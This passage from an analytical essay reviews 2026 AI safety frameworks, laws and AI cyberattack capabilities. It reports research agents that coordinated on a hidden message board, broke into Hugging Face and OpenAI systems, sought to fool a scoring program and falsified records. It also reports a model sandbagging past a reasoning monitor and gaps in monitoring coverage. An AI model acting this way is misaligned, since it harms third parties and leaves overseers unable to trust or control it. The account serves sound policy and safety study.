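Anthropic had the same difficulty with biology. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company's models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk from them is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. In May 2025, it first used the set it calls AI Safety Level 3, which is mainly meant to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons.

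When a company is unsure whether a threshold has been crossed, assuming that it has is sensible while safeguards are easy to apply, but works less well for persuading others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger and help it persuade governments and other companies to respond, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

Tests for more advanced abilities depend even more on judgment. OpenAI's next biological threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help. Since OpenAI can't safely test for that directly, it uses harmless substitutes, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra's results were below every warning score, most of which OpenAI set after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.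 OpenAI also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had found a clue to the answers in the name of a computer setting.

A capability test also assumes that the model is trying. In an experiment for the system card, OpenAI told Astra to give bad answers on purpose to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this in secret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. The findings still make a low score less reassuring than it used to be, though a high score remains good evidence that a model has the ability.

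### The Critical rating for Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In April 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had not yet done so, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

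OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
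| --- | --- |
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Paused some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out a Critical rating and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run under new rules |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical |
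| September 3 | Released Astra with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities |

The evidence for the rating was strong, though not every test supported it. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a well-defended browser and operating system, but Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required a slowdown, but the framework actually used the word "halt". OpenAI let development continue wherever it met the new security rules. The company could argue that it had specified the safeguards as soon as it needed them, so the condition for a complete halt no longer applied. That is a fair reading, but it means OpenAI wrote the standard under pressure and then decided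 for itself that it had met it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the slowdown came at great cost and delayed the company's research. OpenAI isolated its training systems from the internet more strictly and began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools. Monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An AI agent can do a lot in an hour, so this system is better at limiting an attack than at preventing one.

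The two-week pause had a different cause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. That break-in happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so the halt clause couldn't have prevented it.

OpenAI had warned of this kind of hazard in its 2025 framework, saying that models able to get around restrictions such as sandboxes (isolated computing environments) could undermine its ability to control every other risk. At the High level, the framework already called for safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. But OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. It also believes that the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's failure to use its defenses everywhere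 they were needed resembles mistakes nuclear companies made before Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

### How the companies changed their promises

OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, before any model was close to the Critical level. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a high-risk one with appropriate protections. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The new version mainly assessed a model's abilities separately from its safeguards.

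A second change weakened the framework more by allowing OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but a less careful competitor can still lead it to lower its requirements. OpenAI cited Astra's safeguards, not this clause, to justify releasing the model.

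Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, went further. PC Gamer quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

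Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. It gave three reasons: its tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. One of those requirements was to protect a model from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services, which Anthropic had promised without knowing whether anyone could do it. The research organization RAND had concluded that this was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

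The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding and grades its own progress toward them. It also reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it was leading the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and still includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

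Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument has some merit. If three companies are equally likely to cause a catastrophe and one of them stops, the risk falls by at most a third, and by less if the other two speed up. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge to pause is most valuable when competition gives a company a reason to continue.

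Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the levels with impossible requirements, so it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. For anyone who had relied on the promise, withdrawing it is little different from breaking it. Six months later, OpenAI slowed its most important work for several weeks while its rivals carried on, which also slightly weakens the argument from competition. This suggests that a company can manage a short pause alone, but it doesn't show that one could manage a pause of a year.

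### California, New York and the European Union

Legislators have turned parts of these frameworks into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show they meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts.

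| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main target | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, by companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Models the EU considers a systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
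| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks it finds in using its models internally. The Hugging Face break-in began during this kind of internal use. SB 53 doesn't specify any dangerous ability or require a company to halt. If a company weakens its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

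In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and added an office to oversee developers.

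These laws give companies a reason to promise less, because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though it didn't cite the law as a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) describes its Frontier Governance Framework as applying the relevant parts of its broader approach. Promises that appear only in a company's voluntary policy may therefore be harder for a state to enforce.

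The European code requires much more forecasting. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk, based largely on what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions. They must also consider trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. For each systemic risk, they must estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

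The code therefore brings back the dates and probabilities that if-then commitments were meant to avoid. Forecasters have a poor record with such dates, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biosecurity experts showed. Still, the requirement is useful if it makes companies start work on safeguards early, since the duty to act depends on a model's measured abilities, not on the accuracy of the forecast. Under the code, a company also should not release a model whose risks it can't make acceptable, which is closer to a halt than anything in the American laws. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers for failing to meet their duties under the AI Act.

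### Whether thresholds come too late or too early

Critics who fear a sudden danger object that a company can find a dangerous ability only after training a model that has it. By then someone might steal the model, or the model might act on its own during testing. The first warning may also come very late. Within days of first testing Astra's cyber abilities that August, OpenAI found that the model might warrant a Critical rating, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had been rated only High. A lower warning level provides more time if an ability grows steadily, but not if it appears all at once.

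This objection is strongest when a single failure would be irreversible, which is why biologists who worry about mirror bacteria want people to stop well before anyone could make them. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to show that a planned model was safe before training it. That would avoid the delay in testing, but developers would have to make the kind of prediction that if-then commitments let them postpone.

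The opposite objection is that thresholds regulate speculative harms. This is almost unavoidable under OpenAI's criteria, because a danger must be new to qualify, and a new danger has no record of deaths or damage. OpenAI used the same criteria to exclude political persuasion in 2025 because its harms weren't severe or immediate enough. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality and mass surveillance, which the company thresholds don't cover either.

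Safeguards can also hinder ordinary users. SecureBio found that Astra blocked 4.7 percent of harmless biology requests, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its new monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity.

Astra partly answers the charge that these risks are speculative. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that none of its models could pose a severe cyber risk even without safeguards, but 16 months later it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the framework's highest level. The ability was real, although nobody has used Astra to cause harm on the scale the framework describes. That may be because the safeguards worked or because the danger was smaller than OpenAI feared, and a few months without a disaster is too short a time to tell which.

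Setting a threshold too high is the more dangerous mistake, though. If a company sets one too low, users lose some time and some useful answers, and the company can relax it as evidence comes in, as the National Institutes of Health did with its rules for recombinant DNA. A company may discover that a threshold is too high only after someone has used the model in an attack.

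## AI and computer security in 2026

Forecasts about the dangers of AI usually take years to check, but in computer security in 2026 it often took only months. Testers tried successive new models on simulated company networks. Officials issued warnings with rough dates, and some of the harms they had warned about soon occurred.

### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks without human help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared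 with 16 for the next best model. It got stuck on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. A newer version completed both networks in May, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

AISI warned in April that both networks were easier targets than many real ones, because they had no defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organizations defend their computers. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run.

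| Month of report | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

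Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The public uses the model with its safeguards on, so the test better indicates what someone who stole the model could do than what an ordinary customer could.

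The lack of defenders probably matters most, because it meant that AISI's test didn't require evasion. In September the testing company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 100 percent for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85, but 52 percent for evading detection, up from 51. The models improved greatly at breaking in, but may have improved much less at doing so unnoticed.

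### Forecasts of these abilities

People had identified this hazard well before any model had the ability. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a fictional company discovers in January 2027 that its model could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. AISI published its result a month before that date, but its test covered only the break-in.

Most forecasts predicted that these advances would come later than they did. AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its staff specialize in this question and had watched Mythos Preview improve within a month, but they still underestimated the pace. Forecasters had made a similar mistake about an easier hacking test in the predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed.

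Some skeptics thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated. They observed, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it also means a second company had reached the same level.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, some unreleased, could exploit software flaws. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its products have, and some ran for days.

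About 1,200 of these agents found one another and began to cooperate on an improvised message board. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

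Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the test's scoring program worked, though people first thought they wanted to steal the answers. METR found that the agents had worked out a general way to produce any flag within hours. They had also read a paper about the test and inferred that the scoring program would reject flags not obtained in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

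OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains part of the agents' persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Many of them were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and OpenAI had not trained the agents well enough to recognize this and stop.

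Investigators still don't understand why most of the attack ended. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Other agents spent the next six days breaking further into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI stopped the tests after a security alert on July 19 and connected the two events the next day.

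The agents had run programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained complete control of at least one, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Some agents copied private test data to a public page. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or its customers' data. The damage was modest for an intrusion on this scale, partly because the agents were looking for something of little value to anyone else.

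METR's findings about the agents' behavior are the best available, but the investigation was small. OpenAI limited it to seven questions and a short period, and could remove confidential information from the report. The three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity under investigation. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent.

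### What people had foreseen

Researchers had long predicted this general kind of behavior. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist interference, because both help achieve the goal. About a decade ago, OpenAI showed that an AI playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. The agents in July combined these tendencies by seeking access and passwords to get a score they hadn't earned.

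But even people who had spent years thinking about such dangers didn't foresee the details. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five mistaken assumptions in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, communicated little, and wanted the answers. She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and that many tried to falsify records of what they had done. A LessWrong moderator wrote that "that which has been observed was already predicted long ago", but admitted to not having accurately predicted how the agents would reason or that the attack would happen in 2026.

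The scale was hard to foresee because small tests tend to miss rare behavior. If each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of starting something like this message board, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 percent. One agent is enough if the others join in, and METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board soon took part in the attack. A few agents elsewhere in the records refused because they considered it unethical.

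OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test. If those protections also made an agent 100 times less likely to start a board, the chance in the example would fall to 2 percent. It would return to 86 percent if OpenAI ran two million agents, so a company that keeps adding agents has to keep making each one safer to keep the chance low.

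### Interpretations of the break-in

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its most important training. Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorized operation inside an AI company. She thinks they could then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company. Part of her forecast is unusually easy to check because the six months end in February 2027. But a hidden operation might go undetected, so finding none by then wouldn't fully refute her.

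Others found the agents' behavior less sinister. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. One commenter on Cotra's essay thought the agents might have just been trying very hard to complete a task, and another asked why OpenAI hadn't used computers with no internet connection. On these readings, better test design and ordinary security could prevent a repetition.

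The lack of malice is weak evidence against the concerned view, because Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on malice. A better objection to Cotra's forecast is that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, but the falsifications METR noticed were small, obvious tests aimed at the scoring program. An agent would need different aims and more skill to stay hidden from the people running a company. Cotra replies that the same techniques would have worked on records that people read, if the agents had been trying to mislead them.

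The break-in also doesn't meet the 2023 forecasting study's criterion, which requires an evaluator to find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The agents acquired resources, but neither METR nor OpenAI describes them copying a model to another computer and running it there, and most stopped when something shut them down. Some of those that Hugging Face locked out treated the lockout as a temporary fault and waited. The project did outlast individual agents, because new ones could read earlier agents' notes on the board and continue their work. This makes it harder to stop such a project by stopping one agent, but it's still far from surviving a shutdown of the whole system.

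### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Under American negligence law, a plaintiff generally has to show that a careful defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, but doesn't have to show that the exact way it happened was foreseeable. If the court applies a similar standard, the surprises that Cotra describes may not help OpenAI much.

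OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. Agents started leaving messages for one another during training on May 12, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's repair erased the agents' message board, and the company restarted the tests within days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies.

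OpenAI had already conceded in its August account that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. It explained that the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. As at Three Mile Island, the people who needed a warning hadn't received it.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This supports OpenAI's view that it can prevent another such attack, but it could also help California, because OpenAI was already using similar monitoring elsewhere. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

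### The rise in attacks that autumn

People who deliberately attack computers were a more familiar danger, and officials predicted their behavior fairly well. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform both cyberattack and cyberdefense, and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). On August 27, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

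Software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but on September 22 Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still hadn't observed one when the UK's NCSC published its annual report on November 3, so the skeptics still seemed to have a point. Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

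The Five Eyes warning was therefore right about the timing, although "months" could cover quite a long period. Attacks had probably been increasing for about two months before the agency announced the increase, so even people watching for a predicted harm can be slow to see that it has begun. They can still correct a harm that grows over a few months, but might not be able to correct one that does its worst damage in a week.

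The attackers used known methods. They combined automated hacking tools with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to better ones. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the NCSC found good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience, since a company that installs updates promptly is safer whichever model the attacker uses.

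Attacks can still increase greatly without any new method. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 organizations have left a known flaw unrepaired, and that attackers have time to try only one organization in 100. They will break into about ten. If AI lets them try one in five, they will break into about 200, even though every victim could have prevented the break-in by repairing the flaw. The fact that these attacks are preventable is therefore a reason for hope only if those 1,000 organizations make the repairs, which many had neglected for years.

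An NCSC official argued in September that defenders also find it harder than attackers to use AI freely. An attacker who breaks a victim's computer by mistake can move on to another, but a hospital can't let an unreliable AI change its systems. In November NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A month later, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI said that such campaigns had been targeting infrastructure around the world since at least October.

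### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Ordinary good practice would not have prevented this danger. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had informed the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

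Outsiders therefore can't check the details. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running it, but that experts may have to study a subtler result closely. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

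Replacements already existed because of a forecast about quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the problems on which most public-key cryptography depends. This kind of cryptography lets strangers communicate securely. No such computer existed, and estimates of when one would arrive varied by decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still invited researchers in 2016 to submit new methods and try to break one another's. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a promising candidate, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024.

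Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect these standards, which rely on different mathematics. On December 2, the US government urged organizations to adopt the standards faster, and eight large technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The standards were designed to protect against quantum computers, which still aren't large enough to be a threat, but they turned out to help against AI too.

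This worked because the old and new threats both endangered the same methods, all of which depended on a few hard mathematical problems. NIST's project replaced those methods, and the replacements can help no matter who or what finds a way to solve the old problems. A defense against quantum computers alone, such as a treaty restricting who may build them, would not have helped against the new threat.

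Luck also played a part. Nobody chose the new standards for their resistance to AI. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate, so no working system was at risk. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people were still choosing replacements, unless AI undermined all the hard problems together.

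NIST has a partial defense against that. Two of its first three standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third, a backup for digital signatures, relies on a different kind of mathematics. But better AI could threaten both kinds at once, much as a single fire can disable two pumps in a reactor.

The mistake about the cause did more harm to the schedule. The mathematician Michele Mosca suggested a simple rule for deciding when to replace cryptography. Let *x* be the number of years information must stay secret, *y* the number of years the replacement will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old method. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later.

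Suppose a hospital has to protect its records for 10 years, needs five years to switch encryption methods, and expects a quantum computer in 20. It can safely wait five years before starting. If AI makes an attack possible in eight years instead, it is already too late to protect everything. Even if the hospital starts today and finishes in five years, an attacker could expose seven years of recorded messages, sent between two years ago and the switch. Finishing in one year would reduce this to three years of messages.

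Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to stronger encryption several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Switching sooner protects future messages, but nobody can add stronger encryption to copies of messages that an attacker has already made.
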